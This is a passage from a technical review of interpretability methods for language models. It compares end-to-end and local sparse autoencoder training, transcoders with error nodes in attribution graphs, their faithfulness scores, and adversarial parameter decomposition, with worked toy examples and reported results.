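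The size of the advantage depends on the baseline, which was the original SAE recipe. Gated SAEs, a later design that computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, also roughly halved L0 at equal fidelity in many tests, without training on the output. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has compared the two improvements under matched conditions or tested whether their gains add together.

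### The same output by another route

The local and end-to-end SAEs in the table have almost the same δ, but the end-to-end SAE left much larger errors in the activations at every later layer. Training with the downstream terms reduced these errors to almost the same level as the local SAE's.

Some of the end-to-end SAE's error arises because its output vectors are shorter than the original activations. The sparsity penalty favours small activations, and because of normalisation, shorter outputs reduce performance only a little. But later layers still add vectors of roughly the usual size. If the stream has 31% of its normal length, each addition is about three times as large relative to the existing stream. When Braun and colleagues repeated the comparison with normalised activations, the end-to-end SAE's reconstruction improved greatly but was still the worst of the three.

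The rest of the difference needs another explanation. In the earlier two-layer example, the replacement for layer 2 learned to cancel an error from layer 1. Here, every layer after the SAE is an original layer with frozen weights, so none can learn a correction. But the SAE can learn to give these layers an input that the original model would not have given them.

A small example without attention or normalisation shows how. Suppose the stream has three coordinates, $u$, $w$ and $o$, and the prediction depends only on $o$. On ordinary prose, the stream at the SAE is $(x, 0, 0)$, with $x$ positive. The next layer adds $2u$ to $o$, and the layer after that adds $4w$, which changes $o$ only on computer code, where $w$ is not zero. The original model therefore ends with $o = 2x$ on prose.

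An SAE with a feature that writes $x$ into $u$ reproduces the model's output. So does an SAE with a feature that writes $x/2$ into $w$, because the later layer turns it into $4 \times x/2 = 2x$. Both have one active feature and a KL divergence of zero. The sparsity penalty is $\phi x$ for the correct route and $\phi x/2$ for the wrong one, so the end-to-end loss is lower for the wrong one. A researcher studying that SAE would wrongly conclude that the model processes prose with its mechanism for code.

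The downstream terms limit this. After the next layer, the original stream is $(x, 0, 2x)$ and the rerouted one is $(0, x/2, 0)$, a squared error of $5.25x^2$. Unless $\beta$ is very small, this error outweighs the gain in sparsity. The guarantee is also better than for a set of transcoders, because a frozen layer that receives exactly the original input performs exactly the original computation, whereas a transcoder can match an activation by some other mechanism.

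Since layers only add to the residual stream, whatever the SAE leaves out usually remains missing in later layers and increases the downstream error. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the terms penalizing this error may therefore bring back features of little functional importance.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs from different random seeds and matched each feature to the closest one in the other run. Local and e2e+ds SAEs learned similar features across seeds, but purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Apparently many sets of features lead the frozen model to the same output, and the starting weights help determine which set training finds. Features that change with the seed are poor candidates for the ones the network uses.

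Later work makes the stability of local SAEs look less general. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They matched the features of each pair one-to-one, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs on an MLP of the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. For earlier GPT-2 SAEs, including those of Braun and colleagues, they cite over 90%. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, ReLU SAEs were also more stable than those using the newer TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations.

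Training time also affects how similar SAEs from different seeds are. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Instability across seeds therefore also occurs without output training. Braun and colleagues' comparison is still evidence against the purely end-to-end loss, because they used the same model and SAE design for all three targets.

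### The Goodhart objection

Before end-to-end training, researchers used δ to test SAEs that had not been trained on it. One objection to end-to-end training is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to optimise measures of that performance directly.

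The reply works if δ measures what an explanation omits. An SAE with a low δ passes on the information that the frozen layers need for their predictions, at least on text like the training data, regardless of how it reached that δ. A low δ also matters in practice, because whatever the features omit goes into an unexplained error term.

But researchers also take a low δ as evidence that the features are the network's own, and the objection does hold for that inference. Preserving the model's predictions is much less informative when an SAE was trained to do so than when it was trained only to reconstruct activations and could have failed. The end-to-end and local SAEs differ by 0.001 in δ, yet they produce very different activations in the model's later layers.

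Low error in later layers is likewise weak evidence that the e2e+ds SAE is faithful, because the SAE was trained to reduce that error. Its stability across seeds is more convincing because the loss has no term for it. Its features also resemble the local SAE's more closely than the purely end-to-end features do, which is more convincing too, although some are still very different.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* provides a more independent test. It trained TopK SAEs with KL divergence and squared error throughout training, and scored them on SAEBench, a collection of tests of SAE features. These SAEs did notably worse on several tests than other SAEs with comparable next-token loss. One of these tests, RAVEL, checks whether editing features can change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

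The paper suggests that the order of the training text may explain the lower scores. Output training needs whole passages, so each batch contains closely related tokens, while local training can shuffle activations from many texts. But in these comparisons the locally trained SAEs were trained on text in the same order, so the correlations could explain the gap only if they harm output training more than local training. The paper also raises the possibility that the network's real representations are more tangled than those SAEBench scores highly, in which case a more faithful SAE could score lower. The result is good evidence that different features can produce equal performance, but it doesn't show which features the network itself uses.

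### Finetuning the SAE briefly

The main proposal of *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* is to train an SAE locally and use the output only at the end. Out of 500 million training tokens, the last 25 million use the loss

$$L = \tfrac12\left(\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2}{\text{KL}} ,$$

where training recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch and treats it as a constant. (A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) This gives the two terms equal size, and their average equals the old squared error. Any sparsity penalty therefore keeps its relative weight without new tuning. A fixed coefficient would be harder to choose, because the ratio between the two losses ranged from about 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised.

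The finetune reduced δ by 20 to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat training on both terms from the start when the SAE used 40, 80 or 160 active features, and it took about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse and had not finished converging.

Only the SAE's weights change, and no other part of the copy makes errors that the SAE could cancel, so the gain comes from making the SAE's own errors less damaging, as with the linear correction described earlier. More than half of the gain came from adding a rank-2 matrix, which has only two independent directions, to each of the SAE's weight matrices. Once the SAE was finetuned, placing a correction after it brought little further gain. The paper concludes that locally trained SAEs have a common source of error that is easy to correct.

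In another experiment, finetuning on KL divergence alone gave virtually the same next-token loss on new text as finetuning with the squared-error term included, but a much larger reconstruction error. The squared-error term therefore kept the activations closer to the original with almost no effect on performance, which makes a purely output-based loss hard to justify in this setting.

The effect on the features was less consistent. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on RAVEL and on detecting known concepts with single features, but got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs' scores changed less, improving on the spurious correlation test and worsening on RAVEL.

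### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues instead kept the SAE fixed and adapted the language model. They added a small low-rank update $AB$ to each weight matrix $W_0$. Because $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, they contain far fewer trainable parameters than $W_0$. In most of their experiments, they trained on 15 million tokens.

Here the language model compensates for the errors, which in the two-layer example would mean changing the slope of the *original* layer 2 from 0.5 towards 2/3. Adapting the next layer alone gave 88% of the loss reduction from adapting all the later ones. The method can help a great deal when there are many errors to correct. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, the next-token loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. In that experiment, the layers before each SAE were also adapted. They could have learned to produce activations that the SAE reconstructs more easily,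 so some of the gain may come from preventing errors rather than cancelling them.

Adaptation changes the model being studied. Chen and colleagues concede that interpretability research usually examines a frozen model and that their method may be unacceptable for some purposes. They argue that inserting an SAE already alters the model, and that adaptation brings its output closer to the original's. They also checked the activations on 500,000 tokens and found that adaptation brought the streams after the SAE slightly closer to the original ones, which is evidence against the kind of detour that Braun and colleagues worried about.

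Passing that check doesn't show that the original mechanism has been restored. In the two-layer example, the corrected layer 2 also brings the stream back to exactly $3x$, but its slope is still wrong. If a researcher traces a connection through an adapted layer, the result mixes the layer's original computation with its learned correction for the SAE's errors. The adaptation also improved overall loss but made it worse on 37% of tokens.

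Running the adapted weights without the SAE is a more direct test of how far the model has moved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the score rose from 49.3 to 50.0 for Gemma 2 2B and fell from 70.0 to 68.8 for the 9-billion-parameter version. The adaptation therefore does little harm to general ability, but an exam score is too coarse to detect a learned correction of a few hundredths of a nat.

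For a single SAE, adapting the language model instead of finetuning the SAE gains little performance. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* compared the two methods on Gemma 2 2B. Finetuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the language model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

### Training transcoders at every layer

Output training has more freedom in a copy with a transcoder at every layer than in one with a single SAE, because each transcoder can learn to correct the others. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained such copies with a loss that discourages this correction. They wanted to find out what changes when a base language model becomes a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering. They replaced each MLP of the reasoning model with the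 base model's MLP plus a sparse transcoder, called an adapter, that supplies the difference. Each adapter reads the copy's own stream, so this is the error-propagating protocol.

All the adapters were trained together on the KL divergence of the final output, the squared error of the stream at every layer, a sparsity penalty and what Hu and colleagues call a bridging loss. For each layer $\ell$, the bridging loss penalises the KL divergence from the original output when the copy runs up to $\ell$ and the original model runs from there on, and also when the order is reversed. When the original model runs first, the later adapters receive a clean stream, so any correction they have learned for earlier adapters' mistakes introduces an error. When the copy runs first, there are no later adapters to correct the early ones' mistakes.

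Hu and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. When the copy used the base model's MLPs without adapters, its most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. Adapters with an average of 0.1 active features per token reduced this to 13.6%, and those with an average of 10 reduced it to 9.2%. Retraining the MLPs themselves, with no sparsity requirement, reduced it to 8.5%.

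To test whether later adapters were fixing the errors of earlier ones, they replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer. The KL divergence was always lower than with every layer replaced, and it fell steadily as they used fewer adapters. They take this as a sign that each adapter approximates its own layer without relying on later ones.

The test would expose strong compensation. In the two-layer example, the copy with slope 2/3 is perfect when both layers are replaced, but it is off by $0.3x$ with only layer 1 replaced and by $0.33x$ with only layer 2 replaced. Weaker compensation can pass if the layers make other errors too. For example, if the replacement of layer 2 has a slope of 0.54 and also makes an unrelated error of $0.25x$ in another direction, the total squared error is about $0.11x^2$ with both layers replaced, $0.09x^2$ with only layer 1 and $0.07x^2$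 with only layer 2. The partial copies have smaller errors than the full copy, as in the experiment, even though compensation has reduced the full copy's squared error from $0.15x^2$ to $0.11x^2$.

The bridging loss also trained the adapters on two of the three arrangements in the test, with the first few layers replaced and with the last few replaced. It did not train them on the third, in which single layers in the middle were replaced. When Hu and colleagues removed the bridging loss, the squared error of the stream stayed very low, but the KL divergence of the partial copies rose, especially when the last few layers were replaced. Late adapters would do worse on a clean stream if they had learned to correct the errors of earlier adapters, but also if they simply had not been trained on clean input. Either way, a small squared error at every layer was not enough to make the replacements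 interchangeable with the original layers.

These adapters also had an easier task than ordinary transcoders, because the base model's MLPs remain in the copy and the adapters supply only what fine-tuning changed. A transcoder that has to reproduce a whole MLP is likely to leave larger errors, so cancelling them in later layers would improve the output more.

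## Recording the error instead of cancelling it

Ameisen and colleagues use local training and record the errors without correcting them. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

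When the 18-layer copy runs by itself, its top token matches the original's on only half the test prompts. A copy that often gives a different answer can't explain how the original reached its answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore study one prompt at a time and add back whatever the transcoders miss.

### The local replacement model

They first run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns (how much each head takes from each earlier token), the numbers by which normalisation divides the stream, and the output of every MLP. They then build a copy with transcoders in place of the MLPs. Attention patterns and normalisation stay frozen at their stored values. At each layer $\ell$ and each token, the copy adds the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoders' estimate:

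$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat y^{\ell}.$$

This added vector is an error node, and the result is called the local replacement model. The first transcoder reads the same stream as the original MLP, because nothing before it has changed. Its output plus the error node equals the original MLP's output, so the next layer also reads the original stream, and every activation and output matches exactly through to the final prediction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the error nodes are specific to it.

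The error nodes guarantee that the replacement model's output matches the original model's, whatever the transcoders do, so the match is not evidence about mechanism. The outputs would match even if the transcoders always output zero, because the error nodes would then supply the whole output of every MLP.

The error nodes themselves are more informative. In the earlier two-layer example, the replacement of layer 1 adds $0.8x$ instead of $x$, so its error node is $0.2x$ and layer 2 reads the correct $2x$. A faithful layer 2 needs no correction. The compensating layer 2, with slope 2/3, adds $1.33x$ instead of $x$, so its error node is $-0.33x$. Both copies end at $3x$, but the error nodes show which layer makes each mistake. The compensating copy contains two errors of opposite sign, even though its output is exact when it runs without error nodes.

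The definition of the error is partly a convention. A transcoder's output includes a constant term, which could be counted as part of the error without changing the mathematics. *DifFRACT* keeps this term separate so that the error nodes represent only what the transcoder failed to capture.

### Tracing and scoring the graph

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step left is the one that decides whether each feature is active. Researchers can therefore draw the computation as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

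$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation (1 for tokens and error nodes), $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of all the linear paths between them, and $h_t$ is the target's input before the nonlinear step. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there.

Two scores, as defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more. The replacement score is the fraction of paths from the tokens to the output that run entirely through features, weighted by the strength of each path.

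The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output stops at a token rather than an error node. At each node, the walk follows an incoming edge with probability proportional to the edge's absolute size. Because only absolute size matters, two contributions that cancel each other both count in full.

A longer path has more chances to end in an error. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness is 0.8 regardless of path length, but the replacement score is 0.64 for paths of two edges and 0.41 for paths of four.

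On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the PLTs, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 edges with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. Combining these figures gives rough predictions for the replacement scores of $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the reported values. Most of the CLT's advantage may therefore come from shorter paths rather than smaller errors at each step. Shorter paths are an improvement only if the original model's computation is equally short, and it may not be, because a CLT can skip steps that the original model takes.

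Across 260 prompts, moving from PLTs to CLTs raised the average scores more than any other change in method. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns. But scores from different models and prompts are hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even though they explain only 70 to 80% of the variance, less than the CLT for the 18-layer model does. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both scores rose with the length of a conversation, but left the reason open. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee a readable explanation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that the original MLPs, with all their neurons, have a replacement score of 1.

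The graph a researcher reads usually leaves out more than the CLT does. Ameisen and colleagues prune weak nodes and count them as errors. On a prompt about an invented acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while their default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

### Testing the graph on the original model

To test their graphs on the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in turn on 20 prompts, removing its contribution. They calculated the changed MLP outputs for three layers, held these fixed, and let the original model continue from there. They then ranked feature pairs by the first feature's influence on the second in the graph, and again by how much ablating the first changed the second. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.72. A feature's influence on the output in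 the graph also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

This is good evidence that the graphs rank connections sensibly, but part of the agreement was guaranteed. With attention frozen, fixed weights determine one feature's direct effect on another, so an experiment is almost certain to confirm it, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The meaningful test is whether the graph predicts indirect effects, which pass through other features.

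In their case studies, they also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's answer, because setting them to zero did too little. They suspect this is because the features capture each mechanism only partly. If the error nodes carry some of the same signal, ablating the features would leave it in place.

A broader test, based on the paper's definition of faithfulness, disturbs the stream in both models and compares the effects. One layer after the disturbance, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that cosine similarity, the normalised squared error would be at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ even if the effects were rescaled to match as closely as possible. So at that layer the effects were about the right size, and most of the discrepancy was in their direction.

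The discrepancies compounded over later layers, and the sizes became very inaccurate. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, were slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases the number that normalisation divides by, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model holds that number fixed, so it lacks this dampening.

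PLTs performed about as well as CLTs on direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the disturbance, though in the largest PLTs it then grew slightly faster. CLTs therefore have much higher replacement scores without being similarly more faithful.

Error nodes create another difficulty because they stay constant when the stream changes. In the two-layer example, raising the input by 10% should raise the output by $0.3x$. With a faithful layer 2, the local replacement model's output rises by only $0.27x$, because the error node at layer 1 stays at $0.2x$ when it should become $0.22x$. With the compensating layer 2, the output rises by exactly $0.3x$. A test that disturbs only the input would therefore make the compensating layer 2 look more accurate than the faithful one. The reverse happens if the stream is disturbed by $0.1x$ between the layers, because the output then changes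 by $0.15x$ in both the original and the faithful copy, but by $0.167x$ in the compensating copy. One strength of the published tests is that they disturbed the stream at different layers.

Since error nodes can't respond, the local replacement model's response to any change depends entirely on its transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured this response for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found that the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. The 0.8 from the disturbance test is probably higher because much of a disturbance passes straight along the residual stream, which is the same in both models, while the Jacobian isolates the MLP. The two measurements also used different models and transcoders. Still, the 0.3 suggests that a transcoder can estimate an MLP's output well without responding to changes as the MLP does.

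### When the explanation is in the error nodes

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks in scrambled letters and capitals for a program that searches for passwords, and the model refuses. The attribution graph contains refusal-related features at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a researcher can't trace what activated those features. A CLT is likely to reconstruct the request poorly because it is unlike typical text. Such prompts are also among those a safety researcher would most want to understand.

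In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) deliberately created a similar gap. They edited the MLP weights of Gemma 2 2B to change a single fact, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and kept a CLT trained on the unedited model. Over 20 such edits, the replacement score on prompts about the changed fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed appreciably on prompts about other subjects with the same relation and original answer. The CLT still estimated the old MLPs' outputs, so the error nodes supplied the change in those outputs caused by the edit. The local replacement model therefore still matches the edited network's output exactly.

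A chain of five steps shows how the two scores can diverge this much. Suppose the graph starts without errors, and then the earliest step takes 30% of its input from an error node. Completeness falls from 1 to 0.94, because the other four steps are still fully explained. The replacement score falls from 1 to 0.7, because every path passes through the affected step. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score despite an error at its most important step.

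Frozen attention is also unexplained, and neither score measures this, so a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still not show why the model attended to a particular word. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows information flowing from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part.

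### What the errors contain

In an early experiment on SAEs, replacing GPT-2 small's residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as moving the stream the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction errors therefore don't behave like random noise, which would matter little if left unexplained.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the difference but questioned the comparison. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a random direction is mostly one the model hardly uses. They instead moved the stream along the difference between two other activations, either real or randomly generated with matching covariance. The resulting change in output was generally much closer to the change caused by the SAE's error, and nearly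 the same at layer 6, although the results varied considerably between layers. SAE errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other changes in the directions the model uses, which fits the idea that the errors contain features the SAE missed.

Lee and Heimersheim also stretched the errors of the output-trained SAEs described in the previous section. This had little effect until the errors reached a length of about 50, after which the KL divergence rose steeply. For comparison, the typical distance between two activations is 82. Output training had apparently moved the errors to where they have less effect on the model's output.

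A larger dictionary should recover missing features but may not eliminate the whole error. Engels and colleagues split the error into the linearly predictable part described earlier and a nonlinear remainder. At the middle layers they studied most closely, with sparsity held fixed, wider SAEs reduced the linear part but left the remainder about the same size. They infer that the features still to be learned are mostly in the linear part. As a check, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are modest but consistent with the inference.

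The encoder was not the main cause of the remaining error either. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a search for the best combination of features on each input, which reduced the total error slightly and the nonlinear part hardly at all. They also found that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones do. If that holds for transcoders, a bigger dictionary would shrink the error nodes, but the largest errors would still fall on mostly the same tokens.

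One possible cause is that some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained small SAEs on points around a circle. The SAEs "tiled" the circle, with each feature covering an arc. The paper suggests that SAEs may do this at the expense of rarer features.

A rough calculation shows why. If the features are evenly spaced and only the nearest one is active, 8 features leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained and 24 leave 0.6%. If the circle occurs on one token in ten and every activation has length 1, the 16 extra features reduce the average squared error by about 0.0003 each. A feature for a concept that occurs on one token in ten thousand would reduce it by only 0.0001. Training would therefore use those features for the circle and leave the rare concept in the error.

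*The Geometric Wall* (2026) extends the idea to curved surfaces in general. A few features can approximate a small patch of a surface with a flat plane, but the error grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point where the plane touches the surface. The paper found that error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew in layers whose activations were more curved. Curvature was the best single predictor, but the paper's other geometric measures varied with it, so the comparison doesn't establish that curvature is the cause.

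The way features combine may matter too. Small changes to GPT-2's own activations barely affect its output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features, imitating some of the statistics and geometry of real ones, but they lacked this stability. An activation appears to be more than an arbitrary collection of features, so even a complete dictionary might not fully describe what the model relies on.

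Some of the error has no effect on the output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and added a trained linear correction. The resulting copies had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, despite a substantially higher reconstruction error. The paper trained its corrections partly on KL divergence, which may account for some of the advantage. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error without improving the KL divergence, so reconstruction can improve in ways that don't matter to the prediction. The size of an error node alone is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model's prediction it leaves unexplained.

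### The price of a visible remainder

Local training avoids rewarding layers for compensating for each other's errors, while error nodes make an imperfect copy match the model exactly on one prompt. A researcher could also add error nodes to a copy trained on the model's output. They would reveal its compensation as errors at individual layers, which cannot be identified from a correct answer alone.

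Recording the error makes a failed explanation visible. On the scrambled request, the graph is nearly useless, but a researcher can see that it is and which words caused the problem. After a factual edit, the fall in the replacement score is a warning that the CLT no longer describes the model on that subject. A copy judged only by its answers could pass in both cases.

The local replacement model can't predict what the original model will do, because researchers have to run the original on each new prompt to compute the error nodes. The decisive step can also come from an error node, which doesn't show how the original produced it. Because the final output always matches the original's, it can't reveal flaws in the graph. Researchers have to look for those with the replacement score and tests on the original model.

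Researchers can avoid error nodes by explaining the copy's own output. Hu and colleagues used adapters to make a base model's MLPs approximate a reasoning model's, then traced a response written by the adapted copy. They note that tracing a response written by the reasoning model would have required error nodes. Their graphs have no error nodes, but the copy's most likely next token differs from the reasoning model's about 9% of the time. When the two models would have responded differently, the graph explains a response that the reasoning model would not have given, and nothing in the graph shows the difference.

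## Building the replacement from the original weights

The replacements described so far contain newly trained layers, which may not compute what the original layers do. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into pieces and identifies the few that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) from two earlier methods, which researchers had applied mostly to toy models. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Its successor needs less compute and tests pieces by removing random amounts of them.

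### Splitting the weights

VPD writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l = \sum_c u^l_c\,(v^l_c)^{\top} + \Delta^l .$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. For an input $x$, it adds $u_c$ multiplied by the number $v_c^{\top}x$ to the output, so it reads from the direction $v_c$ and writes to the direction $u_c$. Training adjusts both vectors. The remainder $\Delta^l$ is the original matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents, and a penalty on its squared entries keeps it small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows them to represent mechanisms in superposition.

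When every piece is included, the replacement is the original network, so it gives the same output on every input and needs no error nodes. VPD also splits the matrices inside attention, whereas attribution graphs built from transcoders leave them frozen.

An exact sum says little about the individual pieces, however. If the columns of $U$ are the write directions and the columns of $V$ the read directions, then for any invertible matrix $M$

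$$UV^{\top} = (UM)(M^{-1}V^{\top}),$$

so the same weights have endlessly many decompositions into the same number of pieces. The other losses have to select a good one.

### Masks and losses

A separate network learns to predict each subcomponent's importance $g_c$, between 0 and 1, on each token. The subcomponent's mask, the factor that scales it, is

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

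The remainder always has importance 0, so its mask can take any value from 0 to 1. Writing $W'(r)$ for the masked weights and $f$ for the network's output distribution, the reconstruction loss on a text $x$ is

$$L(r) = D\big(f(x \mid W)\,\Vert\, f(x \mid W'(r))\big),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. Ideally $L(r)$ would be small for every permitted $r$, but there are far too many to check. Training therefore uses two samples. One draws each $r_c$ at random from 0 to 1. The other comes from an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the $r_c$ to make the loss as large as it can. The adversary takes three steps per training step and keeps its values from one batch to the next, which is cheaper than starting afresh.

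The importances would all be 1 if nothing pushed them down. For a batch of $N$ tokens, the sparsity penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_c s_c\left[1 + \tfrac12\log_2(1+s_c)\right], \qquad s_c = \sum_{\text{tokens}} g_c^{\,p} .$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so $s_c$ comes closer to a count of the tokens on which subcomponent $c$ matters. The logarithm discourages one subcomponent from serving two unrelated purposes. The penalty is about 433 for one subcomponent with $s_c = 100$, but 384 in total for two subcomponents with $s_c = 50$ each. Without the logarithm, the two penalties would be equal.

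The full loss is half the random reconstruction loss plus half the adversarial one, plus the sparsity penalty and the penalty on the remainder.

### Why every combination has to work

The two-layer example shows how a decomposition could compensate even though its pieces add up to the original weights. Layer 1 has slope 1, which can be split into pieces of 0.8 and 0.2. Layer 2 has slope $1/2$, which can be split into $2/3$ and $-1/6$. Suppose the second piece in each layer is labeled unimportant. The table shows the effect of removing those pieces.

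| Layer 1's piece of 0.2 | Layer 2's piece of −1/6 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | $3x$ |
| Removed | Removed | $3x$ |
| Removed | Kept | $2.7x$ |
| Kept | Removed | $3.33x$ |

The steeper slope in layer 2 makes up for what is missing from layer 1, so only a test that also removes the pieces separately would reject this decomposition.

Random masks alone don't remove the incentive to compensate. If squared error replaces the KL divergence and both unimportant pieces have random masks, the best slope for the piece that layer 2 always keeps is about 0.62. Choosing it over the faithful 0.5 cuts the mean squared error by more than half. Compensating in layer 2 doesn't reduce the adversarial loss, however. If the adversary removes the 0.2 from layer 1 and keeps all of layer 2, the output is $2.7x$ however layer 2 is split, so the worst error is at least $0.3x$. The only way to reduce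 this error is to keep more of layer 1, which is also the faithful solution. A slope of 0.62 doesn't increase the worst error either, so the two losses together discourage strong compensation but may allow a little.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of a decomposition that the simpler test would accept. It has one component for each text in the training data, which reproduces the original model's output on that text and is counted as important only there. One further component, never counted as important, makes all the components sum to the original weights. Keeping only the important component gives a perfect score on every training text, although the decomposition is just a lookup table. The stricter requirement excludes it, because leaving any of the other components switched on would spoil the output.

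The same requirement makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

Random sampling was not enough. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the copy without the adversary, an adversary could later find masks that made it perform worse than random guessing.

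### Decomposing a language model

Researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the embedding matrices, so the decomposition covers 28 million parameters in 24 matrices. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents remained live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of the live ones, had nonzero importance on a given token.

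The table shows the next-token loss for several ways of masking, all without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in the copy | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, unmasked | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
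| All, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the unimportant subcomponents still affect the loss. If they made no difference, the loss would be nearly the same in every row where the important ones are intact. Removing the unimportant ones completely raises the loss by another 0.10 compared with random masks, which leave half of each in place on average.

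The scores in the last three rows would be easy to improve. Bushnaq and colleagues note that training directly on the loss with importances as masks gives almost perfect reconstruction, but they left that loss out of training because a decomposition can "cheat" on it. They cite an SAE with 16 million features that replaced one layer of GPT-4 and left it performing like a model trained with 10% of the compute. VPD replaced the weight matrices of all four layers at once, though in a far smaller model.

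The quality of the decomposition varied across layers. The second layer kept only 848 live subcomponents, compared with 3,709 in the first, and the researchers suspect that its decomposition is somewhat pathological.

They also varied the number of subcomponents available, from half to four times the original number. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and performance stayed about the same. A decomposition that was turning into a lookup table would have used the extra capacity, as transcoders did when their dictionaries grew.

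### Six subcomponents or 150

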